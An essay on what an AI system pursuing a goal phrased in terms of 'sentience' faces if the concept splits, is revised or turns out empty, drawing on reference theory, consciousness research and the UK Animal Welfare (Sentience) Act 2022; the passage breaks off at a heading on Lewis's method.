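# What an AI should do when a value concept fails to pick out a real kind

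## What a real kind is, and three ways a value word can miss one

People describe what they care about in general words such as "suffering", "person" and "sentient", and they tend to use the same words when they give an AI system a goal. These words express value concepts, which are concepts people use to say what they want promoted, protected or avoided. One example is sentience, the capacity for felt experiences that are good or bad for the one who has them. Anyone who gives an AI system the goal of protecting sentient creatures assumes that this capacity exists and is one thing. Scientists could find that the word covers two different capacities, that it refers to something very unlike what people had supposed, or that it refers to nothing at all. An AI system already pursuing the goal would then have to decide what its instructions mean. Philosophers of language have long studied the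 parallel question about scientific words, in work on the theory of reference. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, face it as a design problem.

Take an invented example, the grant case. An AI system spends a charitable fund, and its instructions are to "reduce the suffering of sentient animals". The donors never defined "sentient", because none of them saw a need to. Then scientists establish that two separate mechanisms lie behind everything people had put down to sentience. Mechanism A is a drive to end injury. Mechanism B is a monitoring of one's own sensations. Mammals, birds, fish and crabs all have A, but only mammals and birds have B. Two applications arrive, one to improve conditions for hens, which have A and B, and one to spare crabs, which have only A. The fund can pay for one of them. Suppose also that the crab project would reach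 many more animals for the same money. (Without that, the hens would win by default, since they have everything the crabs have and more.)

The two mechanisms are assumptions made for this case, and whether actual sentience divides anywhere near this line is an empirical question. Within the case, though, the system already knows what goes on inside a crab and inside a hen, and no further experiment would settle which application fits its instructions better.

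Alignment researchers call the general problem an "ontological crisis", which an entry on the forum LessWrong defines as what an agent, human or artificial, goes through when its ontology changes. An ontology, or world model, is the set of objects and properties a system uses to represent the world. The entry gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that motives resting on that faith have become obsolete, perhaps even nonsense. The fund's system has a milder case. Its world model used to contain one property, sentience, and now contains A and B, but its goal is still stated in terms of sentience.

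### Reference and natural kinds

The reference of a word is what it stands for in the world, and its extension is the set of things it applies to. *Reference* (Devitt, 1998) explains that philosophers care about reference because they take it to be the core of meaning, the thing a word contributes to the truth of the sentences it occurs in. "Socrates is wise" is true if and only if the man "Socrates" refers to is wise. Likewise, "Crabs are sentient" is true if crabs belong to the extension of "sentient", but it is hard to say what would put them there. Devitt calls this the central question about reference, the question of what gives a term the reference it has. One old answer, which Putnam (1973) connects with ancient and medieval philosophers, is that the concept behind a word is a list of conditions and the extension is whatever meets them all. Putnam and Saul Kripke rejected that answer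 for words such as "gold" and "tiger", which seem to name natural kinds.

A natural kind, such as zinc, is a grouping whose members share a nature or mechanism that explains why their visible properties go together. White things don't form a natural kind because, as John Stuart Mill remarked, hardly anything follows about an object from its being white. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) contrasts zinc with an arbitrary heap of Trajan's column, the number two and Julius Caesar, and places between them groupings like "culinary vegetables", which are far from arbitrary but reflect human interests. In practice, people can recognize a kind by whether it supports inference, as when a chemist tests one sample of zinc and learns about the rest.

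This bears directly on the fund. If sentience is a natural kind, we can learn about pain in hens from research on pain in mice, and the word has a boundary that nobody had to draw. But if "sentient" is more like "culinary vegetable", people drew its boundary and can redraw it.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a kind a kind. Essentialists hold that each kind has an essence, a property or set of properties that every member must have and that nothing else has. The chemical elements fit this account well. Gold has atomic number 79, and a yellow metal with a different atomic number is not gold, however closely it resembles gold. The elements also have sharp boundaries, since a chlorine nucleus has 17 protons, an argon nucleus has 18, and no element falls between them.

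Living things fit this picture badly, and Richard Boyd offered another for them. On his view, a kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism holds together. Having some of the properties makes having the others more likely, and individuals that depart far from the pattern tend not to last. For example, a malfunctioning pituitary gland can make a person grow well over 2.5 metres tall, but such growth comes with serious disorders and often an early death, so people of that height stay rare. No single property has to appear in every member, and the edges of the kind are fuzzy. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural kinds* reports arguments that many species, and even many chemical elements, would fail to be natural kinds if membership required an essence.

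An essentialist who studies sentience looks for one hidden property that all sentient beings share. A follower of Boyd starts from a cluster of traits that people noticed in themselves and in familiar animals (nursing a wound, learning to avoid what caused it, seeming to attend to the pain) and asks why those traits occur together. In the grant case, they occur together because two mechanisms happen to run side by side in mammals and birds. Hens show all of these traits, and crabs show some of them.

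Boyd's view fits biology more comfortably, but it has a weak point. Carl Craver, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, doubts that nature alone determines whether two mechanisms are of the same kind, or where one mechanism ends and the next begins. He thinks convention plays a part. In the grant case, crabs and mammals share mechanism A by stipulation. A scientist who found a similar drive in quite different nervous tissue would have to argue that the mechanism was the same, and that argument might depend partly on the purpose of the comparison.

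### Three readings of a value word

When a word turns out not to pick out one kind, a system might follow one of three readings. On the description reading, the word applies to whatever fits people's beliefs about the thing well enough. The fund's system would work out what the donors took sentience to be and check which of A and B fits that description. On the example reading, the word applies to whatever is of the same kind as the cases people learned it from. The system would start with the dogs, cats and fellow humans from which the donors learned the word and identify what they have in common. On the reaction reading, the word applies to whatever draws the relevant response from the person using the word, or would draw it under stated conditions. The system would work out whether the donors would respond to crabs with the same concern once they understood what crabs are like.

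Each reading roughly corresponds to a way developers now give values to AI systems. Some values are written as principles, which naturally raise the question of what they describe. Others are given as labelled examples, with one case marked harmful and another harmless. Others come from human feedback, where people rate a system's answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The correspondence is loose, because a rating is itself a kind of labelled example, and a written principle often comes with illustrative cases. A single system may also learn from all three sources at once. This makes it hard to put off choosing a reading forever, because the sources can match on every case anyone has checked and still differ on crabs.

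### Splitting, revision and emptying

Jade is the standard example of splitting, the discovery that one word covers two or more different kinds. Jade looks like a single mineral, but it is either jadeite or nephrite, which have different compositions. A chemist who knows only that a bangle is jade can infer little about its structure until a test shows which mineral it is.

The grant case is also a splitting, but everything that has B also has A, so one extension lies inside the other. In the jade case the extensions don't overlap, because no mineral is both jadeite and nephrite. Homology in biology is a closer parallel. Biologists call structures in different species homologous when the species inherited them from the same structure in a common ancestor, as bats inherited the wing and humans the arm from the forelimb of an early mammal. *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change* (Brigandt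 2005) recounts how, over the last few decades, developmental biologists adopted the word and came to apply it also to repeated parts of a single body, such as the vertebrae of one spine. Comparative biologists do not count those as homologous, so two concepts are now in use, and one covers more than the other.

Brigandt argues that the difference in extension comes from what each group uses the concept for, and that neither the samples biologists started from nor the descriptions they gave can explain it. Comparative biologists want to carry findings from one species to another, while developmental biologists want to explain why the same structure keeps reappearing. The argument partly applies to a fund, which also has a purpose. But the split in the grant case comes from a discovery nobody was looking for, rather than from a new research programme as it did with "homology", so the donors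 may have no settled purpose that favours either side.

In a revision, people discover that the thing exists but lacks features they thought central to it. People once counted whales as fish. When naturalists classified them as mammals, nobody concluded that there were no whales. People kept using the word for the same animals and dropped the belief that they were fish. For the fund, a revision would be learning that sentience is a single capacity after all but lacks something the donors had thought essential, such as always being obvious to the creature that has it.

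Emptying is the discovery that nothing matches a concept, as happened with phlogiston. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the escape of a substance called phlogiston from whatever burned. After Lavoisier, chemists explained burning as combination with oxygen, and they came to believe that phlogiston had never existed. The fund would face an emptying if scientists found that nothing in hens, crabs or human beings matches the idea of a felt experience.

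A system can't diagnose which failure has occurred before choosing a reading, because the diagnosis depends on the reading. Suppose the chemists had introduced "phlogiston" as a name for whatever causes the visible effects of burning. The word would then have referred to their actual cause, and the episode would count as a revision. Nola (1980) raises this problem against Kripke and Putnam, arguing that on their theory no word could enter science and later prove to refer to nothing, so theoretical beliefs must help fix what a word refers to. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, similarly objects that a purely causal theory risks making "phlogiston" refer to deoxygenated gas. A strict description reading can err in the opposite direction. If being a fish had been part of the definition of "whale", the word would have referred to nothing, and there would have turned out to be no whales.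 The description reading therefore requires only a good enough fit. How good is enough remains a problem, since Papineau finds nothing in scientific or everyday thinking that separates the assumptions that define a term from those that merely use it.

Three more ordinary troubles look like these failures and need different handling. One is vagueness. Soames (2023), in *The Possibility of Partial Definition*, treats vague predicates as partially defined: there are conditions sufficient for the word to apply, other conditions sufficient for it not to apply, and things that meet neither. A man of middling height is neither clearly tall nor clearly not. The resemblance to crabs is real, since in both cases the rules for the word fall silent. But a vague word gives out along a scale, and speakers more or less expect it to. In the grant case there is no scale. Crabs have A outright and lack B outright,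 and the donors had assumed that nature drew a line for them to find. (A word can suffer from both. An animal with a very feeble version of A would be a vague case on top of a split one.)

Plain ignorance is different because someone who knows more can correct it. Devitt, arguing against description theories, notes that many people cannot tell an elm from a beech. Their words still stand for different trees, and a botanist could teach them the difference. The fund was in the same position about crabs before the scientists reported, but afterwards there was no expert who could settle the question.

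Moral disagreement is harder to separate from disagreement about the word, because "sentient" is in the instructions to mark what matters. Still, two donors could agree on which animals the word covers and disagree about whether a hen's suffering counts for more than a crab's. They could also agree that both animals deserve help and disagree about whether the fund's wording provides for it. A system that treated every dispute about the word as a moral dispute would miss the second disagreement, and might mistake a donor's doubt about the wording for indifference to crabs.

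### Newton's "mass" and partial denotation

The best-known treatment of a split word takes its example from physics. Newton's mechanics has one quantity called mass. Einstein's special relativity has two that could inherit the name. Rest mass, also called proper mass, is the same at every speed. Relativistic mass grows with speed: for a body of rest mass *m* moving at speed *v*, it is

*M* = *m* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

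where *c* is the speed of light. A body with a rest mass of one kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms at sixty per cent of the speed of light. At the speeds of carts and cannonballs, and even of planets, the difference is minute, which is why Newton and his successors had no occasion to notice that there were two quantities to distinguish.

Field (1973), in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference*, argued that there is no fact about whether Newton's word "mass" referred to relativistic mass or rest mass. Newton held that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. He also held that a body's mass does not change with its speed, which is true only of rest mass. Either interpretation makes one of these central claims false, and Field saw no basis for preferring one interpretation over the other.

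Field concluded that Newton's "mass" *partially denoted* both rest mass and relativistic mass, and fully denoted neither. It would be too drastic to say the word referred to nothing, because a Newtonian who put an object on a pan balance and reported a mass between 1.21 and 1.22 kilograms made a true report. The word also wasn't ambiguous in the way "bank" is. An ambiguous word has one definite meaning each time it is used, whereas every use of Newton's "mass" stood in the same relation to both quantities. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) counts this among the less sweeping doubts about reference, since it concerns only particular words.

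This idea comes with a rule for whether a sentence that uses a failed concept is true. The properties the concept might stand for are its candidates. We read the sentence once for each candidate, as though the word denoted only that candidate. The sentence is true if it is true on every reading, false if it is false on every reading, and otherwise neither.

| A Newtonian's claim | Read as rest mass | Read as relativistic mass | Verdict |
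|---|---|---|---|
| This object, just weighed, has a mass between 1.21 and 1.22 kg | True | True | True |
| To accelerate a body from one given velocity to another takes more force if its mass is greater | True | True | True |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True | Neither |
| A body's mass is the same at every speed | True | False | Neither |
| Momentum is mass times velocity, and a body's mass is the same at every speed | False | False | False |

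In the last row, a conjunction is false although neither half of it is. This looks odd at first, but it is the attractive part of the account, because Newton's theory as a whole was mistaken even though a historian could not single out any one of these sentences as the mistake.

Not everyone accepts Field's diagnosis. Thomas Kuhn had drawn a more radical conclusion from the same example. In a passage that Norton (2010) quotes in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, Kuhn says that the things Einstein's terms refer to are "by no means identical" with the things Newton's terms refer to. John Earman and Arthur Fine argued, in reply to Field, that Newton's word had referred to rest mass all along. Some of the physics supports their view. The physicist Matt Strassler points out that if mass means relativistic mass, the equation for momentum still holds, but Newton's equation that force equals mass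 times acceleration holds only for some directions of the force. He thinks that treating Einstein's theory as Newton's with relativistic mass added leads to many mistakes. If relativistic mass is that poor a successor, perhaps it shouldn't count as a candidate for what Newton's word denoted, in which case the word denoted rest mass fully and not just partially.

Norton's own proposal explains why such disputes go differently for different words. A word can keep its referent despite a good deal of error if no other possible referent is close to it. Suppose coins weigh about five grams each and a bag of them weighs 51 grams. We infer that the bag holds ten coins, not 10.2, because coins come in whole numbers. When possible referents are close together, the same small error is enough to change which one the word refers to. According to Field, "mass" had exactly two close candidates, and so does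 "sentient" in the grant case.

### The rule applied to hens and crabs

With A and B as the candidates, "Hens are sentient" is true, since hens have both. "Crabs are sentient" is true if the word stands for A and false if it stands for B, so it is neither true nor false. "Crabs are not sentient" is also neither, so the word gives no more support to a donor who wants crabs taken off the list than to one who wants them kept on. A donor would be in Newton's position if he believed both that fish are sentient and that nothing is sentient unless it monitors its own sensations. Neither belief is false by Field's rule, but no candidate makes both true.

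These verdicts don't yet settle which projects to fund. The system could fund a project only if it is true that the animals are sentient, in which case the hens would get the grant. Or it could refuse a project only if that is false, in which case the crabs would remain eligible. Because everything with B has A, the strict policy gives the same results as deciding that "sentient" means B, and the lenient policy gives the same results as deciding that it means A. So a rule that seemed neutral between A and B favors one of them once the system acts on it. The effect of each policy also depends on how the instruction is worded. If the donors had written "never harm a sentient animal", a system that applied the word only where it is true would be cautious about language but would leave crabs unprotected.

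The fund also has to compare projects, and the rule helps even less with that. The crab project reaches many more animals, so "The crab project would relieve more suffering of sentient animals" is true on A, provided that a crab's injury counts for roughly as much as a hen's. That ranking is false on B, where the opposite ranking is true. Neither ranking is therefore true, and a system built to pick the project with the larger effect has no basis for choosing.

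Even the verdict that hens are sentient depends on the list of candidates. Suppose we add a third, a capacity to remember pain and dread its return, and only mammals have it. "Hens are sentient" then stops being true, though nothing about hens has changed. Lengthening the list can remove truths but never add any. Real kinds offer a way to limit the list. Papineau holds that the candidates for a theoretical term should include only natural properties and kinds, which rules out gerrymandered inventions such as "has A and was hatched on a Tuesday". This restriction excludes less if John Dupré is right that the world contains countless overlapping classifications, all of them real. Gardeners call the calla a lily, while botanists place it outside the lily genus, and Dupré thinks both are sorting plants by genuine similarities.

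Papineau thinks imprecise definitions are mostly harmless, because usually only one thing in the world comes close to fitting. When two things do, and the imprecision leaves unsettled what a word refers to, the remedy is to tighten the definition. Physicists could do that with "mass" by agreeing on which of the two they meant. The fund's donors, its system and the scientists who found A and B could each tighten "sentient", but there is no reason to expect them to tighten it in the same way.

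## Whether sentience is one real kind

The grant case assumes a split, so we can't use it to judge how likely one is. For actual sentience, splitting has the most evidence, mainly from research on human pain. If experiences are physical states, some revision is likely, because people believe things about their own experiences that could hardly be true of a physical state. The case for emptying rests almost entirely on philosophical argument.

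Part of the difficulty is that the definition of sentience combines two things. A sentient creature has experiences that feel good or bad. This requires phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the creature, and valence, meaning that some of its states are positive or negative for it. Birch (2022) considers each without the other. We can imagine a being that sees, remembers and thinks but never enjoys or minds anything, which David Chalmers calls a Vulcan, after the characters in *Star Trek*. And a reinforcement learning algorithm represents some outcomes as better than others, though most people assume it feels nothing. So sentience could fail to be one kind even if consciousness is one, and most of the research concerns consciousness.

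### Looking for a cluster

Bayne and Shea, in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, propose to study consciousness the way medical researchers studied hepatitis. Doctors once diagnosed hepatitis from jaundice, fever, the patient's history and an examination of the abdomen. Researchers then looked at which signs went together and found one variety that spread in outbreaks and another that took longer to develop, which they later connected with blood transfusions. Different viruses turned out to explain the patterns. Doctors now test for the viruses, and a test result can overrule a diagnosis based on symptoms.

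Signs of consciousness include being able to report a stimulus, acting on it deliberately and remembering it afterwards. Researchers using the natural-kind strategy ask whether such signs come and go together in humans and, if so, why. The standard for a kind is fairly permissive. Its properties must occur together more often than chance would predict, and for a single reason. In 2020 Birch proposed a version for animals that cannot report what they perceive. He supposes that conscious perception makes a group of abilities easier, and suggests looking for three: linking two stimuli across a gap in time, relearning quickly when a rule reverses, and linking information across the senses. A researcher studying bees would first check whether they have all three, then present stimuli in ways that prevent conscious perception in humans and see whether the three abilities fail together.

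Several results would count against sentience being a single kind. Its signs might vary independently, or they might split into two groups with separate causes. They might also cluster in humans for a local reason, such as the layout of blood vessels, which explains why strokes tend to damage certain abilities together. Bayne and Shea would accept an explanation from brain anatomy, but such a cluster would tell us little about crabs. Their model case, hepatitis, ended in a split. The word is still a good one for an inflamed liver, but researchers looking for a single virus behind it would have found several.

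In 2017, Stanislas Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider proposed splitting the concept of consciousness. They argued that the word conflates wakefulness, the availability of information throughout the brain, and the brain's monitoring of its own processing. (The last is close to mechanism B.) Bayne and Shea take the possibility of a split seriously because science has precedents. Nobody clearly distinguished heat from temperature before Joseph Black, for example. But heat and temperature together account for everything the old concept covered. Bayne and Shea see no good argument that availability and monitoring do the same for consciousness, and without one, a scientist who measures them may be studying something else.

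Ian Phillips objects that researchers disagree from the start about which signs to use, and that the choice could change how many clusters they find. Bayne and Shea reply that the initial disagreement is smaller than it looks, and that groups with different starting points should converge as they add more signs, if there is one kind to converge on. They concede that two groups might instead converge on different kinds, as one laboratory might have found the hepatitis A virus and another the hepatitis B virus.

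Extending the results to other species is harder. Bayne and Shea draw an analogy with nitrogen, which people had observed only as a gas. Once chemists knew what nitrogen was, they could see that its being a gas depended on ordinary temperatures and pressures. Similarly, someone who understood what produces the signs of consciousness in humans could work out which signs a conscious crab might lack. A list of correlations wouldn't be enough to work this out. In the grant case, scientists who studied only mammals and birds would see every sign of sentience occur together and would reasonably report a single kind. They would discover their mistake only when they studied crabs, or a mammal in which injury had disabled one mechanism and spared the other.

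### When pain comes apart

People with pain asymbolia feel pain but don't seem to mind it. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier, Sergio Starkstein and Ramón Leiguarda described six such patients, all with damage involving the insula, a region folded deep inside the cortex. The patients could tell sharp from dull and recognised painful stimuli as painful, but they did not pull away normally, and some smiled or laughed during the tests. In 1999 Markus Ploner, Hans-Joachim Freund and Alfons Schnitzler reported the reverse in a man whose stroke had damaged the areas of cortex that register touch. When they applied a painful laser pulse to his affected hand, he could not describe the sensation or say exactly where it was, but he found it clearly unpleasant and wanted to avoid it.

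Something similar happens in healthy people. Pierre Rainville and colleagues (1997) had volunteers put a hand in painfully hot water and used hypnotic suggestion to make the pain more or less unpleasant. The volunteers' ratings of unpleasantness changed a good deal, while their ratings of intensity stayed much the same.

These cases suggest that pain has a sensory part and an unpleasant part, but Colin Klein disputes this for asymbolia. He points out that these patients also fail to react to threatening gestures, and argues that they have lost a general capacity to care about their bodies. If so, their pain itself may be ordinary. This account fits asymbolia well, but it is less able to explain the stroke patient, who cared a good deal about a sensation he couldn't describe.

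In *The Complex Reality of Pain* (2020), Jennifer Corns argues that each episode of pain results from many sensory, emotional and cognitive mechanisms, and that the combination varies so much between episodes that scientists can generalise very little about pain. She concludes that pain is not a scientific kind, and that researchers would explain and treat it better with narrower categories. She does not deny that pains are real, and on her view "pain" is still a good everyday word, somewhat as "culinary vegetable" is.

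Less of this carries over to sentience than one might expect. The fund's donors care about experiences that are bad for the animal, and an asymbolic patient's pain apparently is not bad for him. So the sensory part of pain falls outside sentience, and the unpleasant part could still be a single kind, perhaps one that pain shares with thirst and fear. To split sentience itself, researchers would need to find the badness without the feeling, in states that drive a creature away from something although it experiences nothing.

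Some evidence suggests that humans can have unconscious valence. Birch cites an experiment in which Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues (2007) flashed sums of money too briefly to be seen consciously, and people still made more effort for larger sums. Birch treats this result as only suggestive, and a later study by Lina Skora and colleagues supports the view that people need awareness to learn from rewards. If unconscious valence does exist in humans, it resembles mechanism A operating without mechanism B, and the grant case would be a fair caricature of the real situation.

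### One concept and two physical properties

Even if no such split turns up, the concept may fail to single out one physical property, as Papineau argues in *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002). Birch works out what this would mean for animals. The argument applies to a popular form of materialism, on which experiences are physical states although nobody could deduce this from the concepts involved. A materialist of this type already has to revise the ordinary view of experience, rejecting, for instance, the beliefs that nothing physical could explain it and that its whole nature is open to the person having it. Those beliefs therefore cannot help fix what the concept refers to. Little except people's habit of applying the concept to certain of their own states can do so, and the concept refers to whatever physical property those states have in common.

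The word "sentience" could refer to at least two properties. One, which Birch calls F, is a functional role that a state plays in the mind, such as entering a "workspace" that makes information available for memory, reasoning and speech. The other, N, is the neural mechanism that plays this role in humans. Every human state with F also has N, so people cannot tell them apart by introspection. Many other animals may have F without N. N probably depends on the neocortex, which evolved in the mammalian line after it split from the others, while birds, fish, crustaceans and octopuses may well have F in a different form. Papineau holds that nothing in the concept of sentience, or in how people use it, makes it refer to one property rather than the other.

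This would be worse for the fund than the split between A and B. Hens are the safe choice in the grant case because they have both mechanisms. If the candidates were F and N, hens would have at most one. "Hens are sentient" would then be neither true nor false under Field's rule, and only mammals would clearly qualify.

Nicholas Shea had suggested a solution in 2012: a concept refers to whatever property explains the successful predictions people make with it. Birch applies this to Peter Carruthers's example of a man who calls certain places "that sort of neighbourhood", in a region where low deprivation and low gun ownership always occur together. If the man also predicts that litter in such places will soon disappear, and is usually right, low deprivation explains his success, so on Shea's view his phrase refers to low deprivation. We use "conscious" in successful predictions too, for example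 that people will remember what they consciously saw. Birch answers that F and N explain this success equally well, F in terms of cognition and N in terms of neurons. Predictions about birds or robots might favour F, but we could count them as successes only if we had already decided that "conscious" covers things without N.

Birch seems to be right about humans. One could still prefer F because it supports more generalisations across species, which doesn't require deciding beforehand what "conscious" means. But that choice would rest on a general preference for broad kinds, which doesn't come from how people use the word. Dualists avoid the problem because they believe in a special property that fits the beliefs the materialist rejected, but they have to explain how anyone could find out whether a hen has it.

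### The 2025 test of two theories

Birch assumes for the sake of argument that scientists will one day agree on a single F and a single N, but they are some way off. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest direct test so far, run by the Cogitate consortium, which brought together supporters of the two rival theories and researchers committed to neither. Workspace theorists hold that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, in a surge they call ignition, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central part. Supporters of integrated information theory identify consciousness with a network's power to influence itself, and locate it mainly towards the back of the cortex.

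The two sides agreed in advance on what would count as passing or failing. Neutral teams then tested 256 people: 120 in fMRI scanners, 102 with magnetic recording from outside the head, and 34 epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull. Participants looked for particular targets among faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds.

| Question | Workspace prediction | Integrated information prediction | Result |
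|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain carry what a person sees? | Prefrontal cortex has to carry it | The back of the cortex carries it, and prefrontal data add nothing | Both areas carried the category (face or object). The back carried orientation, while prefrontal cortex mostly did not. Prefrontal data added nothing. |
| How does the brain maintain an experience? | Prefrontal surges when the picture appears and when it vanishes | Activity at the back for as long as the picture lasts | A prefrontal surge at the start and none at the end. Sustained activity at the back for category, but not for orientation. |
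| Which areas synchronise? | Briefly, visual areas with prefrontal cortex | Continuously, areas within the back of the cortex | The agreed measure supported neither side. |

The strongest evidence against the workspace theory was the missing surge of activity when pictures disappeared. None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern in the main analysis, although the same region responded strongly when pictures appeared. The strongest evidence against integrated information theory was the lack of sustained synchrony. This result counts slightly less against the theory because only 12 electrodes were in the relevant early visual areas, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex. A second, exploratory measure found brief links of the kind workspace theorists expected. The consortium declined to name either theory the winner.

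None of this settles whether consciousness is one kind. Every participant saw the pictures clearly, so the experiment did not compare conscious with unconscious perception. It also did not involve pain or pleasure. It tested where each theory places its mechanism in the human brain, because nobody could test the mathematical or computational core directly. In Birch's terms, the workspace theorists' proposal about N did badly, but they could keep F by moving the mechanism elsewhere in the brain.

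Later work has not resolved the matter. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, published in October 2026, draws its main conclusion about measurement rather than the theories, noting that some higher-order theories make the same prefrontal prediction as the workspace theory. (Higher-order theories hold that a state is conscious when the brain represents itself as being in it.) If several theories predict the same activity, testing for it cannot show which of them is right. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test the two theories in monkeys and mice. Because monkeys and mice are both mammals, even a clear result would leave open whether hens and crabs are sentient.

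### Whether there is anything to find

Keith Frankish thinks sentience, as people usually conceive of it, does not exist. In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016), he accepts that brains register injury, react to it and produce reports of agony, but denies that any of these states has a private, indescribable felt quality. In his view, introspection misrepresents brain states as having such qualities, and a science of consciousness should explain why.

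Critics of illusionism usually reply that an illusion of pain is just pain. A straight stick can look bent in water, they argue, but someone who seems to herself to be in agony is in agony. Frankish answers that "seems" need only mean that her brain represents her as being in a state with a felt quality, and a brain can represent what isn't there. Chalmers takes illusionism more seriously than most of its opponents do, but he is still more certain that people feel pain than that any argument to the contrary is sound. It is hard to see what evidence could change either side's mind, because illusionists and realists can agree on everything a brain scan shows.

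For the fund, whether illusionism means an emptying depends on what went into "felt". If the donors' concept required an indescribable quality, then nothing is sentient. If it required only whatever is going on in a person who screams at a burn, Frankish has corrected a mistaken belief about sentience, and the hens still qualify. Eric Schwitzgebel has tried to define consciousness by examples so as to leave such qualities out of it. (Whether suffering would still matter if Frankish were right is a separate question.)

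In *Consciousness Semanticism* (2022), Jacy Reese Anthis reaches a similar conclusion without appealing to illusions. He observes that the standard definitions of consciousness, such as "what it is like" to be something, are vague, whereas the question "Is this entity conscious?" presupposes a precise property that the entity either has or lacks. Because the definitions don't specify such a property, Anthis concludes that consciousness, in the sense such questions imply, does not exist.

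But vague words usually still apply to some things. "Bald" is vague, yet some men are clearly bald. Someone undergoing surgery without anaesthetic is a clear case of consciousness if anything is, and we can ask whether she is conscious without assuming that the word is precise everywhere. Anthis's argument is much stronger for crabs. The definition of consciousness may not settle whether they are conscious, and on his view no experiment would settle it until somebody made the word more precise.

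### Sentience as a specification

*Engineering Sentience* (Demin, Webb and colleagues, 2025) makes the concept of sentience more precise by defining "functional sentience" in terms that an engineer could implement. A system has it if it processes sensory signals that are both assertoric and qualitative. An assertoric signal presents something as fact, and the system can't dismiss it. For example, the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after you have measured them. The paper models this with a weighted sum, α*S* + Σβ*ᵢCᵢ*, where *S* is the signal, each *Cᵢ* is a piece of conflicting information, and α is much larger than every β*ᵢ*.

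A qualitative signal reflects the system's own state, is immediately available to its central processing, and has a place in a structure of similarities, as red is closer to pink than to blue. The similarity has to hold among the system's own signals, for example as distances between patterns of activity in a neural network, which are easy to calculate. A system doesn't meet this condition just by knowing from books that people find red close to pink.

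Demin and colleagues use pain to argue that both conditions are needed. If a machine labels a signal "sharp pain" but cannot tell whether it is more like a dull ache or the stroke of a feather, the signal is not qualitative, and the machine lacks the feeling people care about. A second machine's signal stops having any effect as soon as the machine checks for damage and finds none, which is not how anyone's pain works. They think a machine whose pain signals met both conditions would almost certainly find them distressing.

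The asymbolic patients make this last step doubtful. They can compare one pain with another, and presumably could not argue themselves out of feeling pain, yet it doesn't distress them. The definition doesn't require that anything be good or bad for the system, and Demin and colleagues speak of giving a machine sentience for colour while leaving out pain. Their word therefore covers some things that the donors' "sentient" does not. It may also leave some out, since their sketch requires a model of reality that can disagree with the senses, and they doubt that simple creatures such as insects have one. Bayne and Shea would probably say that Demin and colleagues are now talking about something else. But Demin and colleagues don't claim that theirs is the only definition, and an engineer who wants to avoid accidentally building a machine that suffers needs some specification to check against.

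### A law that lists animals

The UK Parliament legislated on sentience without waiting for these questions to be settled. Its *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* does not define sentience. It defines "animal" as any vertebrate other than a human being, any cephalopod mollusc (octopuses, squid and their relatives) and any decapod crustacean (crabs, lobsters and their relatives). The *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) from Defra, the department responsible, confirm that the Act treats all these animals as sentient. The Act set up a committee that reports on whether ministers have paid "all due regard" to the ways a policy might harm "the welfare of animals as sentient beings", and ministers must respond to each report within three months. The European Union treaty that inspired the law also left "sentient beings" undefined.

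Crabs and octopuses were not in the original bill. Defra had commissioned a review of the evidence in 2020, for which Birch, Burn and colleagues drew on more than 300 studies (*Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, 2021). They defined sentience as the capacity to have feelings, chose eight criteria, and rated their confidence that each group of animals met each one.

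| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs |
|---|---|---|
| Receptors that respond to harmful stimuli | Very high | High |
| Brain regions that integrate information | Very high | Very high |
| Connections between the two | High | Low |
| Responses that painkillers or anaesthetics alter | High | Very high |
| Weighing a threat against a reward | Medium | Low |
| Flexible self-protection | Very high | Very high |
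| Learning by association | Very high | High |
| Valuing painkillers or anaesthetics when injured | High | Very low |

A low rating means that the evidence is thin, not that the animals failed. High confidence that an animal met seven criteria counted as very strong evidence of sentience, which is the grade octopuses received. High confidence on five counted as strong evidence, which is the grade true crabs received. Birch describes an experiment in which Robyn Crook injected pygmy octopuses with acetic acid. The octopuses groomed the spot until she numbed it, and came to prefer the chamber where they had received the anaesthetic.

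Counting criteria in this way does not show that they occur together for a single reason. Nicola Clayton, who wrote the review's foreword, wondered whether some of them tend to go together, such as the two about painkillers. The criteria also mostly concern something like mechanism A, and none directly tests for anything like B. The grades were enough for Parliament's purposes. The government moved an amendment adding both groups on 6 December 2021, after members from across the House of Lords called for it, according to the UK Parliament's *Lords discuss key areas of Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill*.

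The Act lets the Secretary of State add invertebrates by regulation if both Houses approve. It gives no power to remove a group, so removing crabs would require new legislation. The Lords considered an amendment to tie additions to scientific evidence, but the Act contains no such condition. Other British laws cover different animals. The Animal Sentience Committee's *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’* (January 2026) reports that the law on zoos covers insects, the law on veterinary surgery leaves out fish, and scientists still need no licence for painful experiments on crabs. The committee wants the 2022 list to apply throughout, and notes a growing discussion about some insects and arachnids.

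If scientists announced tomorrow that crabs have A and lack B, the Act would still cover crabs, because it lists them by name, whatever "sentient" refers to. The fund's instructions use the word but include no list, so for its system the discovery would put the crabs' status in doubt. The Act's list doesn't help with animals that aren't on it, though. A minister deciding whether to add spiders, with evidence that they have A and no sign of B, would have to decide what sentience is without instructions from Parliament.

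## Following the description

The fund's donors left no list of animals, but they had beliefs about sentience. On the description reading, those beliefs determine what the word refers to. The philosopher David Lewis worked out the most careful version of this idea. He developed it for words that scientists introduce with a new theory, then applied it to ordinary words for states of mind.

### Lewis's method

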